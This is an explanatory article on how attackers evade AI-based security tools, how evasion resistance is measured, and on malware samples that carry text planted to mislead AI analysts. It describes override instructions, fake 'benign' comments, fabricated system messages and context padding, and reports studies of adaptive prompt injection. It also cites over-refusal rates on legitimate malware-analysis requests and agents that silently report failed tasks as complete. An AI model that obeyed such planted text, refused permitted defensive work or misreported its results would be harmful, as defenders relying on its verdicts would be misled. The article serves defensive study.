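# Evasion attacks on language-model security tools

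## What language-model security tools do and where an attacker can reach them

A language-model security tool is a product or pipeline in which a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, helps decide whether something is malicious, vulnerable or safe. The tool may inspect a program, a change to source code, an email, an alert from a monitoring system or an add-on for another AI system. Its decision is called a verdict. Security teams receive far more material than people can read, and a language model can explain in plain language what unfamiliar code does.

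Evasion means changing an input at the time of inspection so that the tool misses something harmful in it. The malware still runs, and the phishing link still leads to the false login page. In data poisoning, someone plants examples in a model's training data, so the model is damaged before it inspects anything. In jailbreaking, a chatbot's user words a request so that the model produces something its developer trained it to withhold. An evader is usually not the tool's user. The user is a defender with a legitimate question about a file, and the attacker, who wrote the file, wants the tool to answer it wrongly.

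### The main kinds of tool

Malware triage, the sorting of incoming files by how much attention they need, has one of the longest public records of any use of these tools. VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that runs uploaded files past dozens of antivirus engines, added a feature named Code Insight in April 2023. At launch, Code Insight summarized some incoming PowerShell (a Windows scripting language) files in plain language, using only the file's content and not the antivirus results (VirusTotal, 2023). It now runs on Google's Gemini models, and VirusTotal also collects judgments from independent AI systems (VirusTotal, 2026).

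Code-review tools look for vulnerabilities, meaning flaws an attacker could exploit, in software that may have been written in good faith. OpenAI's *Codex Security*, a research preview, first builds a threat model that describes a project's entry points, its sensitive data, and the places where trusted and untrusted parts meet. It then scans the whole codebase or individual changes, tries to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated environment, and proposes a fix for a person to review.

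Microsoft sells a Phishing Triage Agent that examines emails employees have reported as suspicious. According to Microsoft, a language model analyzes the text, screenshots, threat intelligence and the results of opening links and attachments in a safe environment, then classifies the report as a real threat or a false alarm. Microsoft has extended the agent, in a preview version called the Security Alert Triage Agent, to investigate alerts about cloud systems and user accounts, such as signs of cryptocurrency mining or of someone trying common passwords across many accounts.

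Another group of tools protects other language models by looking for prompt injection, which is text inside the inspected material that the model treats as an instruction. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* is a pair of small classifiers that label text "benign" or "malicious" and output nothing else. Meta's model card *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* limits the task to explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, and lists attacks designed to bypass the classifier as a known weakness. According to Microsoft, its counterpart, Prompt Shields, scans documents, emails, web pages and the output of an AI agent's tools for hidden instructions.

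Add-on scanning is the newest of these uses. OpenClaw is an AI agent that runs on a person's own computer and can execute commands there. Its users extend it with agent skills, which are installable folders of instructions and scripts, mostly from a public marketplace named ClawHub. In February 2026, OpenClaw began to pass every skill on ClawHub through VirusTotal, including Code Insight (The Hacker News, 2026). By then, VirusTotal had analysed roughly 3,000 skills and found hundreds of malicious ones, 314 of them from a single publisher (*From Automation to Infection*, 2026). One of the 314 posed as a Yahoo Finance tool. No antivirus engine flagged it, because the package held almost no code. Users who followed its written set-up instructions would download a trojan from elsewhere and run it. Code Insight caught the skill by reading those instructions.

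### From collection to prompt

Suppose an attacker writes a script that collects saved passwords and disguises it as a printer utility. The pipeline that processes the script in this example is a composite of the public products above, and few tools have every stage in exactly this form.

The tool first has to collect the script, and it doesn't collect everything. At launch, Code Insight saved computing resources by skipping files that were very large or closely resembled ones it had already processed. Microsoft's phishing agent examines an email only after an employee reports it, so a message convincing enough that nobody reports it never reaches the model. ClawHub computes a fingerprint of each skill package and reuses the Code Insight verdict if VirusTotal already holds one for that fingerprint. The attacker controls the submission's size, packaging and resemblance to known files, and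 also how much of the harmful content it contains. The finance skill contained directions to malware but not the malware itself, so a scanner that doesn't follow the directions has only a page of prose to examine.

The next step is text extraction. A script is already text, but a compiled program needs unpacking, which undoes compression or encryption, and decompilation, which reconstructs approximate source code from machine instructions. When Google Cloud ran 1,000 Windows programs and libraries through Gemini 1.5 Flash, a lightweight model now several generations old, the model took an average of 12.72 seconds per file, not counting unpacking and decompilation. The model therefore judges a reconstruction of a compiled program. If the attacker's packing defeats the unpacker, or the extractor drops a section, the model may get incomplete text with no sign that anything is missing. Extraction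 can also include text that human readers don't see. Microsoft (2026) found instructions on GitHub, the code-hosting site, in comments that a browser hides but an AI agent receives along with everything else.

Models accept a limited amount of text at once, and long inputs cost more to process, so pipelines truncate or split them. Prompt Guard 2 accepts up to 512 tokens (words or fragments of words), which is somewhat under 400 English words. Meta advises developers to split longer inputs into segments and scan them in parallel. The attacker controls the length of the script and the position of the harmful lines. A tool that keeps only the opening misses whatever follows, and one that splits its input judges each segment without the surrounding text. Sometimes an over-long input produces no verdict. According to older preview documentation, Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* returned an error for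 anything above 10,000 characters. The surrounding software then either lets the input through, which is called failing open, or holds it back, which is called failing closed.

The pipeline now assembles the prompt, which usually contains a standing instruction about the model's role, the analyst's question, the contents of the script, perhaps details such as the file name, and a request for an answer in a fixed format. The attacker wrote the script, which is often the longest part of the prompt.

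### One stream of text

A language model uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, adds one to the sequence, and repeats. The analyst's question and the attacker's script both enter this computation as tokens. Developers put markers between them and train models to give more weight to text in the position reserved for instructions. But the markers are tokens too, and the extra weight is a learned tendency that varies with wording and context. An ordinary language model has no separate component that checks where a sentence came from before the sentence affects the answer.

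Database software solved a similar problem by letting programmers send a query separately from the values a user typed, so the database engine never executes those values as commands. Antivirus signatures do not have the problem, because even a file that fails to match a rule cannot change it. Neither approach is easy to apply to a language model, because the tool is useful only if the script's names, comments and text strings influence its answer.

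Vendors warn users about prompt injection. Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Reviewer* is an add-on that checks proposed code changes on GitHub, and its default model dates from August 2025. Anthropic warns in the tool's notes that it is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted contributions. Under that advice, it should not review a stranger's code, which may be hostile, unless a maintainer has looked at it first. OpenClaw told its users that a carefully written injection "won't show up in a threat database".

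Even if a model could reliably separate instructions from data, false data could still mislead it. A comment in source code can state that a dangerous line is safe without giving any command, so a model can correctly treat the comment as evidence and still be misled. In *ALIBI*, their study of attacks on AI code reviewers, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) point out that a reviewer must decide how much weight to give a claim it cannot check, and that checking every such claim would often be impractical because it would mean repeating outside analyses.

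### From reasoning to action

While the model reasons about the script, anything the attacker wrote can affect its judgment, including function names, comments, the order of the parts, and the amount of harmless code around the harmful lines. The model may misread unusual code even without any trickery. It may accept a false statement or follow a planted instruction. It may also refuse to process the input, because malware resembles the material its safety rules cover. OpenAI's *Frontier intelligence for cybersecurity* advertises "fewer unnecessary refusals" with Daybreak Blue, a form of access for approved defenders, which suggests that refusals had been interfering with legitimate work.

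Software around the model then turns its answer into a verdict. The answer can arrive in the wrong format or too late. Anthropic's reviewer, for example, stops after 20 minutes unless the operator changes the limit. That tool also runs a second pass that discards types of findings that are likely to be noise, including denial-of-service flaws, which let an attacker overload a program. A genuine flaw of a discarded type goes unreported even if the model found it. Without the filter, however, developers would receive many trivial warnings.

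The harm from a wrong verdict depends on what happens next. ClawHub automatically approves a skill if Code Insight finds it benign, adds a warning if it looks suspicious, and blocks the download if it looks malicious. Daily rescans may catch a malicious skill that an earlier scan passed. Microsoft's triage agent closes alerts it classifies as false and leaves those it classifies as real threats open for an analyst. Marking a phishing email as harmless is therefore the more serious mistake, because the email leaves the queue, whereas an analyst can still correct a harmless email marked as phishing. Analysts can also correct the agent in plain language. It stores approved corrections and applies them to later cases, so one bad correction could affect many verdicts, although that would be closer to poisoning than to evasion.

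Codex Security proposes repairs but does not apply them, so a person remains at the end of the process. Other tools are relying less on human review. In 2023 VirusTotal said it was crucial for an analyst to oversee Code Insight and interpret its output in context. In April 2026 the company described experiments in which AI agents consult Code Insight while making their own decisions, instead of a person checking the output afterwards. An attacker who fools a security agent, a tool that can take actions itself, can gain more than a missed detection.

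### What the attacker knows

Researchers classify attacks by the attacker's knowledge of the tool. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internals and can calculate how each change to an input would shift the verdict. Anyone can get the internals of Prompt Guard 2, because Meta publishes the model for download. Most commercial tools run on the vendor's servers, so outsiders see only their answers and are limited to black-box attacks. An answer that explains the verdict gives the attacker more information than a bare label, because it shows which evidence the verdict rested on.

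Wu and Nita-Rotaru assume a black-box attacker, who cannot see the detector's design or its weights (the numbers it learned in training). The attacker can still query a locally installed copy, with no limit on attempts and no abuse monitoring, and read the detector's explanation after each attempt. This assumption is realistic for a detector that anyone can install, but it overstates the attacker's access to a hosted service that restricts queries and monitors for misuse.

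An attacker who gets no answers from the tool has to prepare the input on another model and use it unchanged, which is called a transfer attack. The sender of a phishing email is often in this position. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to the particular tool or defence, which usually requires some feedback. Knowing the pipeline around the model also helps the attacker, and much of that information is public. Vendors document their size limits, and Microsoft notes that a public GitHub project displays the configuration of its automated workflows.

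### Earlier detectors, and what language changes

Evasion attacks are older than language models. The spam filters of the early 2000s scored an email by the words in it, and spammers responded by adding words common in legitimate email. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi, Pedro Domingos and colleagues described this as a game in which the filter and the spammer each adjust to the other. A year later Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek measured how much feedback from the filter helps a spammer. They found that adding 150 words or fewer got half of the blocked spam through without any feedback, and that 30 words were enough when the spammer could learn from test messages.

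Researchers later began to calculate how to evade detectors instead of guessing. In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues evaded a detector of malicious PDF files by following its gradient, the direction of change that lowers its score fastest. The same year Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too slight to see could make an image classifier mislabel a picture. Commercial products were also vulnerable. In 2019 researchers at the firm Skylight Cyber got known malware past Cylance's machine-learning antivirus by appending text taken from a video game. Attackers have also developed hundreds of techniques for evading sandboxes, which run a suspicious program in isolation and watch it. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025), an analysis of malware containing a failed instruction to AI analysts, predicts that attackers will likewise develop ways to evade AI auditors.

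In the attacks on spam filters, the PDF detector, the image classifier and Cylance's antivirus, the attacker exploited the statistics of a machine-learning model. Words added to spam, for example, shifted a sum that the filter calculated. A tool that reads natural language, by contrast, responds to what a sentence means, so an attacker can try a command or a false assurance without using mathematics or knowing how the model works.

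Natural language also lets an attacker try to fool a detector without risk of breaking the program. Wu and Nita-Rotaru separate the formal channel of source code, which determines what a program does, from the natural-language channel of comments, names and documentation, which the compiler ignores. An attacker who alters the formal channel has to keep the program working, but comments can hold any text. Yet a tool that ignored written language would have passed the finance skill on ClawHub, as the antivirus engines did. Defenders have begun to treat the planted text as a clue. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a malware-hunting toolkit, released by Cisco's Talos group in September 2026, that includes a search filter for strings addressed to AI analysis systems.

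## How exposure to evasion is measured

Researchers measure a tool's exposure to evasion by comparing its verdicts on harmful inputs with its verdicts on altered versions of the same inputs. They usually report the result as one percentage. That percentage depends on which inputs they counted, how they treated missing verdicts, how much effort the simulated attack involved, and how they decided an attack had worked.

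### Recall, flips and resistance

Clean recall is the share of harmful inputs a tool catches when nobody is trying to evade it. For example, a hypothetical tool that catches 800 of 1,000 malicious samples has a clean recall of 80%. Testers then alter the samples in two ways. Attack A makes the tool miss 120 of the samples it had caught, and attack B makes it miss 160. Each changed verdict is called a flip. Forty samples flip under both attacks, so 240 (120 + 160 − 40) flip under at least one.

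In the table below, N is the number of harmful samples, C is the number caught before any attack is applied, F is the number that a single attack changes from caught to missed, and U is the number that at least one attack changes in this way.

| Measure | Formula | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean recall | C / N | 800 / 1,000 = 80% |
| Conditional attack success rate, A | F / C | 120 / 800 = 15% |
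| Conditional attack success rate, B | F / C | 160 / 800 = 20% |
| Union success rate | U / C | 240 / 800 = 30% |
| Complete resistance | (C − U) / C | 560 / 800 = 70% |
| Recall under attack | (C − U) / N | 560 / 1,000 = 56% |
| Loss of recall | U / N | 240 / 1,000 = 24 points |

*Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (Sun, Oprea and Wong, 2026) introduced complete resistance as a measure for AI code reviewers. It is the share of vulnerabilities caught in the original code that the reviewer still catches under every attack in the test. Multiplying it by recall on the original code gives recall under attack, so a reviewer with 70% complete resistance and 80% original recall would have 56% recall under attack. The result depends on which attacks are tested. Adding an attack can lower complete resistance but never raise it, so a vendor that tries two attacks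 will tend to report a better figure than one that tries ten.

The union rate applies to an attacker who can find out which attack works on each sample, or who can submit both versions. An attacker who had to choose one method in advance for every sample would flip at most 20%.

Testers leave out the 200 samples that the tool missed even without any disguise, because an attacker doesn't need to disguise a sample that already gets through. Counting these samples as successful attacks would raise the union rate to 44% by including the tool's ordinary misses. The rate would fall to 24% if they were counted as failed attacks, which would wrongly imply that the tool had resisted attacks on samples it never caught.

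But leaving them out makes tools harder to compare. Suppose a second tool catches only 300 of the same 1,000 samples, and the two attacks together flip 30 of those. Its union success rate is 10%, which looks far better than the first tool's 30%, but under attack it catches only 27% of the malware, while the first tool catches 56%. To make the rates comparable, *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) attacks only the malware that every detector in the comparison catches when unmodified. The success rates then refer to the same files, but the shared set omits malware that only the better detectors catch, so a reader still needs each detector's clean recall.

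An attack's measured success rate also depends on whether it counts samples that the method cannot improve. *Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors Using Control Flow Graphs* (2026) reports an attack on a detector that uses RoBERTa, an older language model. The attack succeeded in 87.7% of all attempts, and in 97.2% when those samples were excluded. The lower rate is more relevant when an attacker has to disguise one particular file, and the higher rate when the attacker can choose from many.

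### When the tool gives no verdict

A tool under attack sometimes returns no verdict. Suppose the model refuses to process 80 of the 560 samples that neither attack flipped. If the tool fails open, it lets those 80 through and stops only 480, so recall under attack is 48% instead of 56%. Complete resistance drops to 60%, and the attacker's union success rate rises to 40%. If the tool fails closed, it holds back the 80 samples and recall stays at 56%, but it also holds back any harmless file that the model refuses.

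Sun and colleagues counted refusals and unreadable answers as resistance, so an attack succeeded only if the model explicitly called vulnerable code benign. This rule made little difference in their study because more than 99.9% of the answers were valid verdicts. But if a tool's model often refuses and the tool accepts code when it gets no valid verdict, the same rule would leave many misses uncounted.

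Refusals have been common in security work. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analysed 2,390 requests that students sent to language models while defending computer networks in a competition. The models, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the requests and 34.3% of those about malware analysis. These figures include vague answers that avoided usable detail, so outright refusals were rarer. The rates may differ on current models. Campbell and colleagues point out that a person can rephrase a refused request, whereas an automated agent may fail silently and report the task as complete.

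*Beyond Refusal* (2026), a study of models that analyse vulnerabilities, distinguishes refusals from a less visible failure, in which the model answers but explains or locates the flaw badly. Software can recognize a refusal and pass the file to a person, but it has no such cue when a poor answer arrives in the expected format.

Scoring methods borrowed from jailbreak research can count successful evasions as failures. A jailbreaker wants the model to comply, so a refusal is a failed attack. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) prints a list of phrases for detecting refusals automatically, and any response that contains one counts as a failed attack. The list includes "is not", so a tester who used it on a malware scanner would record "this file is not malicious" as a failed attack, even when the file was malware and the attack had succeeded.

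### Checking that the attack caused the miss

An evasion counts only if the altered sample remains harmful. If an edit stops malware from running, a benign verdict is correct and the attacker has gained nothing. *PhantomCall* (2026), a study of attacks on machine-learning malware detectors, therefore separately reports the share of successful evasions that keep the malware's original behaviour. Sun and colleagues used a weaker check. They compiled a subset of their altered code and scored edits that broke compilation as failed attacks, but they did not run the programs to confirm that they behaved as before.

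For a prompt-injection detector, the equivalent check is whether the injections it misses go on to influence the model it protects. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports this check for two production detectors. The injections they missed worked on the target models 39–44% of the time, and the ones they caught worked 37–46% of the time. Missed injections were therefore about as likely to work as caught ones, although more than half of those missed would have had no effect.

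Control edits help show whether verdicts flip because of the attack's design or simply because the sample changed. A control edit changes the sample about as much as the attack does, but does not target any weakness in the tool. If random edits flip nearly as many verdicts as the attack, the tool is sensitive to change in general. In one comparison by Sun and colleagues, random text flipped 13.2% of the verdicts, while text of the same length optimized against a model flipped 91.5%.

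### Verdicts that change on their own

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same file can get different verdicts on different runs. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) asked six models to find known vulnerabilities in four add-ons for the website software WordPress. They used five prompts and ran every test three times, with no attacker involved. Claude Opus 4.6 found the known flaw in 55% of cases in the first run, 70% in the second and 65% in the third. Gemini 3.1 was the most consistent, with the same outcome across all three runs in 95% of cases, but it also missed the flaw in all three runs more often than any other model.

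Newer models' verdicts also vary between runs. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports ten runs on each of 26 prompts, with models including Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. On average, about 81% of the runs on a prompt gave the most common verdict for it.

Random variation between runs can make useless attacks look effective. Suppose a tool has a 5% chance of missing a sample it normally catches. If testers try five edits that do nothing and run each once, the tool will miss about 23% of samples at least once (1 − 0.95⁵), assuming the runs are independent. Testers can estimate this effect by submitting the unaltered sample as many times as they submit altered versions.

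Testers can also set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses tokens, to zero. This reduces variation between runs but does not remove it. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), two small models at temperature zero produced identical text across five runs for only 73.4% and 17.6% of prompts. Their decisions varied much less than their wording, and a single run was 98.7% reliable in showing whether the model would refuse.

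Researchers disagree about how often an attack has to work before it counts. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, argue that one success may be luck. When they counted a jailbreak as successful only if a judging model classified it that way ten times out of ten, measured success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The fall disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, which shows that it came from randomness in the judge. For evasion, the sensible rule depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. The sender of a single phishing email needs it to pass the first time, while someone who can keep resubmitting an add-on to a marketplace needs only one wrong verdict.

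### False alarms

A tool that flags everything has perfect recall and is impossible to evade. Two of the models that Sun and colleagues tested tended towards this, flagging 70% and 54% of 500 harmless functions as vulnerable. A vendor can improve its resistance figure by making its tool flag more inputs, but its customers' analysts then have to review the extra alerts. Evaluators therefore need to measure recall, resistance and the false-positive rate (the share of harmless inputs that the tool flags) at the same settings.

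Evasion also lowers the share of alerts that are real. If the tool in the worked example receives 9,000 harmless files along with the 1,000 malicious ones and flags 5% of the harmless files, it produces 450 false alarms. Without evasion, 800 of its 1,250 alerts are real, or 64%. Under both attacks, 560 of 1,010 are real, or 55%.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed test runs the same attacks, prepared in advance, against every tool. It takes few resources, and other researchers can repeat it exactly. But developers may have built or trained a defence against those specific attacks, and a real attacker who fails can try something else. An adaptive test lets the simulated attacker do the same.

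In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team adapted its attacks to each defence, using automated methods and human testers, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Success usually meant that a model followed a planted instruction or produced forbidden material, so these rates are not directly comparable with the share of a security tool's verdicts that an attack flips.

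Part of the study used AgentDojo, a set of tests in which an AI agent handles work such as messages and travel bookings while exposed to outside text meant to redirect it. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against two 2025 models, both old by December 2026. The fixed test used a single standard attack template, and the adaptive test used an automated search.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
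|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Guard (Meta's injection detector) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (Google's commercial filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard (another injection detector) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (runs the task twice and compares actions) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed test could not show whether a defence helped GPT-5 Mini, because the template failed every time, with or without one. The adaptive test shows that Spotlighting and PIGuard helped that model considerably and Prompt Guard did not help at all. A larger fixed set of templates would probably have revealed more than the single template did. The table also omits the effect of the defences on legitimate tasks. With PIGuard in place, the share of these tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed fell from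 74% to 39%.

The automated attacker could send up to 800 queries per scenario, and when it faced a detector, it saw the detector's confidence score as well as its decision. It seldom needed all 800 queries. In the scenarios where it succeeded, the median number of queries ranged from 13 against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence to 110 against GPT-5 Mini with MELON. A phishing sender who never sees a verdict would do worse, so these rates are best read as estimates for a patient attacker with access to the product or a close copy of it.

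Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded on every one, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favours the humans, since many people worked on each scenario and the search had one run. The best participant who tried all 29 reached 75%. Most individual attempts failed, but a low success rate per attempt offers little protection when attackers can easily try many times. In the MELON challenge, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded against any model, yet participants still produced 69 successful attacks on that defence.

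Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, examined how the number of attempts changes the result. They wrote 21 scenarios in which a language model does a job, such as reviewing code or assessing an email, and a second model tries to manipulate it through text the job requires it to read. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and remembers earlier ones, while the defender has no memory of them. Across 945 contests, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles. Their developers have since superseded all three models.

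When Jain and colleagues scored only the attacker's first turn, attacks succeeded in 0% of contests against Opus, 0% against GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. Over 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and they were still rising when the contests stopped. The 15-round figures in their conference abstract are slightly different, ranging from 8.3% to 19.0%.

Extra attempts do not fully explain the increase. In a separate control on three scenarios, attackers with 15 tries won 13 of 36 contests when they could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies, and none of 36 when they could not. Jain and colleagues also recorded winning attacks and replayed them unchanged. The replays worked 67% of the time on the model that had originally lost and 12% of the time on the others. A vendor that tests its product with attacks collected against someone else's model may therefore see few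 successes even if its product is weak.

Opus and Gemini had opposite weaknesses that the averages did not show. In a larger follow-up, Opus revealed a protected password in 30 of 60 contests, and Gemini did so in 3 of 60. Gemini accepted a forged authorization in 26 of 60 contests, and Opus never did. Most of the original pairings had only five contests per scenario, and zero successes in five is statistically compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%. With zero in 60, the upper limit is 6%.

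Among the scenarios closest to real security tools, the attacker got a suspicious vendor email rated safe in 3 of 45 contests and got a code reviewer's approval in 17 of 45. Some of those approvals may have been correct, because the attacker sometimes submitted a repaired version of the vulnerable code. When Jain and colleagues excluded approvals that mentioned a repair, the number of successes across the whole benchmark fell from 108 to 97.

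### Who decides that an attack succeeded

Jain and colleagues counted those 108 successes by checking specific parts of each answer. When they searched the whole answer for forbidden content instead, they counted 152 successes in the same 945 contests. In some of the additional cases, the defender had only repeated a forbidden string that the attacker supplied.

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in Garak, an open-source program that sends attack prompts to a language model and counts how many succeed. The team, from Fujitsu Research of Europe, ran 25 categories of attack against three models and collected about 23,000 answers. They labeled the answers twice, once with Garak's own evaluators, which mostly look for particular words or patterns, and once with a language model, Grok 4.1, given general instructions for recognizing a successful attack.

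The two evaluators disagreed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. In one category, which tests whether a model goes along with false claims, they disagreed on 97%. The attacks and answers were identical, so the difference came only from the evaluators. Erez and colleagues estimate that the choice of evaluator can raise or lower a reported success rate by as much as 33%.

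To find out which evaluator was better, Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, label the answers in the 22 disputed categories. It agreed with Garak's evaluators 72% of the time and with Grok 89% of the time. This is evidence in favour of Grok, the language-model judge, but the labels used for comparison also came from a language model. The team checked GPT-5.2 against a person on 200 answers and found 93% agreement, although the person was one of the authors. Garak's simpler rules were more accurate than Grok in four of the 22 categories, and a majority vote of three language models did slightly worse than Grok alone.

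Results are easier to score when a tool must answer "malicious" or "benign" than when it writes a summary for an analyst, as VirusTotal's Code Insight did at launch. With a summary, someone has to decide whether "unusual, but consistent with an installer" counts as a detection or a miss. Nasr and colleagues found that automated attackers can also learn to exploit a flawed scoring rule and earn high scores without achieving the attack's goal, so they checked every successful attack by hand.

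### What to ask a vendor

The vendor in the worked example could honestly advertise several figures from the same test. The tool withstands attack A 85% of the time, and its average across the two attacks is 82.5%. Its complete resistance is 70%. Under attack, it catches 56% of the malware, or 48% if some samples end in refusal and go through.

A buyer can avoid relying on the vendor's choice of headline figure by asking for the counts behind it. These include how many harmful samples the vendor used and how many the tool caught before they were modified. Of those it caught, the buyer needs to know how many each attack made the tool miss, how many it missed under at least one attack, and how many ended in a refusal or an error. The buyer also needs to know how many harmless inputs the tool flagged at the same settings, and whether the shipped product fails open or closed. For a security agent,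 the vendor should also report any actions it took.

The figure should also come with a description of the attacker. A vendor should say whether its testers adapted their attacks to this product, how many attempts they had, what feedback they saw, and whether anyone outside the company took part. "No successful attacks" means little if the testers only ran a public list of attacks once. Results broken down by type of attack are more useful than an average, because the people attacking the buyer may favour the one type that works.

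Finally, the vendor should state the model version and the date, and confirm that the test covered the whole product, including the stages that unpack, extract and shorten a file. Vendors replace the models inside their products, sometimes within months, and a resistance figure for the old model may not hold for the new one. A buyer can reasonably ask for the same test after each change, including the unaltered samples to check for any change in clean recall.

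## Text planted in malware to mislead or stop an AI analyst

Some malware contains text that has no effect when the program runs but is meant for a language model that might inspect the file. Researchers first saw this in a script from January 2025, and by September 2026 they had found it in a macOS backdoor, in a worm that steals passwords, and in an attack on a target in Ukraine. In most of these cases, researchers did not test whether the text works, and the few published tests suggest that it fails more often than it succeeds.

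### What the planted text is for

The simplest aim is a false "benign" verdict. The malware's author inserts a comment describing the script as harmless, or an instruction to report it as clean. If the model relies on the description or follows the instruction, the suspect's own statement influences the verdict without being checked against the code.

Other attackers try to stop the model from answering. If a file contains a request that models normally refuse, such as one for help with weapons, the model may refuse to analyze the file, as though the analyst had made the request. Fake error messages can have a similar effect on an AI agent by making it act as though its session has failed. These attacks get malware through if the pipeline fails open, meaning that it allows a file when the model gives no verdict. A pipeline may do this unintentionally, for example if it blocks a file only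 when the model's answer contains the word "malicious".

A malware author can also pad a file so that the harmful part falls outside the model's context, the amount of text it can process at once. A pipeline that truncates the file then records the model's answer about the opening, which may be correct, as a verdict on the whole file. Padding can also work when the whole file fits, because a few harmful lines are easy to miss among thousands of harmless ones. Training a model to distrust claims inside files does not prevent this, because padding doesn't have to contain any claims. But the pipeline can easily record that it truncated a file, which at least shows that the verdict is incomplete.

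### From FRUITSHELL to GuardBreaker

The earliest known example is FRUITSHELL, a short PowerShell script that connects a victim's computer to an attacker, who can then run commands on it. The author named the variables after fruits and, in a two-line comment at the top, told AI systems that the file needed no analysis and only generated prime numbers. Fetterman (2026) notes in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* that the script contains no code for generating primes. A model that compared the comment with the code could therefore have recognized the lie.

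Google's threat-intelligence group reported that FRUITSHELL was in active use, while Recorded Future's *AI Malware* describes it as a script for penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission. Both accounts can be right, since criminals often use testers' tools.

Other people soon copied the comment. In the 15 months after FRUITSHELL first appeared on VirusTotal, Cisco's Talos group found the same words in nine more scripts, which it attributes to at least four different actors. None is a version of FRUITSHELL, and they range from simple scripts to an advanced collection that Talos tracks as ROZESHELL. Copying a comment takes little effort, so its spread is not evidence that it works. Nine is a minimum, because a search for the exact words would miss rephrased versions.

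Skynet, malware that an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded to VirusTotal in early June 2025, contained text telling an AI model to forget its earlier instructions, act as a calculator, and confirm by reporting that it had detected no malware. Check Point Research gave the program to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both carried on with their analysis. Check Point describes a single test of each model, and both models are now several generations old. The tests also covered only this particular wording, which Check Point itself thought poor.

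The rest of Skynet looked unfinished. It read files that can include a user's private login key, but printed them on the screen instead of sending them anywhere. It also included older kinds of evasion, such as checks for signs of a virtual machine, the simulated computer on which analysts often run malware. Check Point suspected that Skynet was an experiment, but could only guess at the author's motives.

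A year later, planted text appeared in a working attack. On June 8, 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of six packages on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. The packages are used mostly by university research groups and biotech companies. The malicious versions carried Shai-Hulud, a worm that steals passwords and access keys and uses them to infect more packages. *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (Raj, 2026) describes a JavaScript file of more than five megabytes that opened with a comment of about a hundred lines, followed by the working code. In the comment, the attackers imitated a classified briefing, declared the model's safety rules suspended, and asked for instructions on making biological and nuclear weapons.

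Security companies interpreted the text differently. Raj, of Endor Labs, calls it padding that pollutes the part of the file AI tools read first. Researchers at Socket thought the attackers were probably trying to provoke a refusal, according to SC Media. StepSecurity found text that told the model to ignore the code below and classify the package as clean. ESET lists the Socket and StepSecurity findings separately within one broader campaign, so different packages may have carried different text.

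Despite the comment, Endor Labs reported the packages, and PyPI quarantined each one between 3 and 23 minutes after publication. Even so, stolen data began to reach the attackers' GitHub account within about 20 minutes. Raj points to warning signs that an analyst can see without reading the file. The attackers had uploaded the packages with a JavaScript program instead of the usual Python tools, and the new version numbers matched no release in the projects' public code.

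The most elaborate published example is a macOS backdoor uploaded to VirusTotal in May 2026. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) reports that the backdoor gives its operator a command line on the victim's computer and can collect browser data and a copy of the file where macOS stores passwords. SentinelLABS attributes it with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea. The backdoor contains 38 fabricated system messages, about 3.5 kilobytes in all. Some report an expired login, a full disk or a lack of memory, and others give false warnings about security flaws.

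The messages imitate the markers that an analysis program might use to separate its own instructions from the sample's contents. If the imitation works, the AI agent mistakes part of the malware for a report from its own software. It may then abandon the analysis, cut it short or refuse to continue, so the attackers did not have to convince it that the file was harmless. SentinelLABS examined the file without running it and reports no test of the messages on a model. It also mentions leaked Shai-Hulud code containing a string meant to stop Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, from analysing the code.

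ESET also describes a malicious package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Its main file repeated a flattering phrase typical of chatbots tens of thousands of times before the harmful script began. The researchers who found it believed that the author wanted to fill the context window of any language model analyzing the file. A tool that examined only the start of the file would have missed the script. However, such heavy repetition is easy to detect without a language model, and few legitimate programs would need it.

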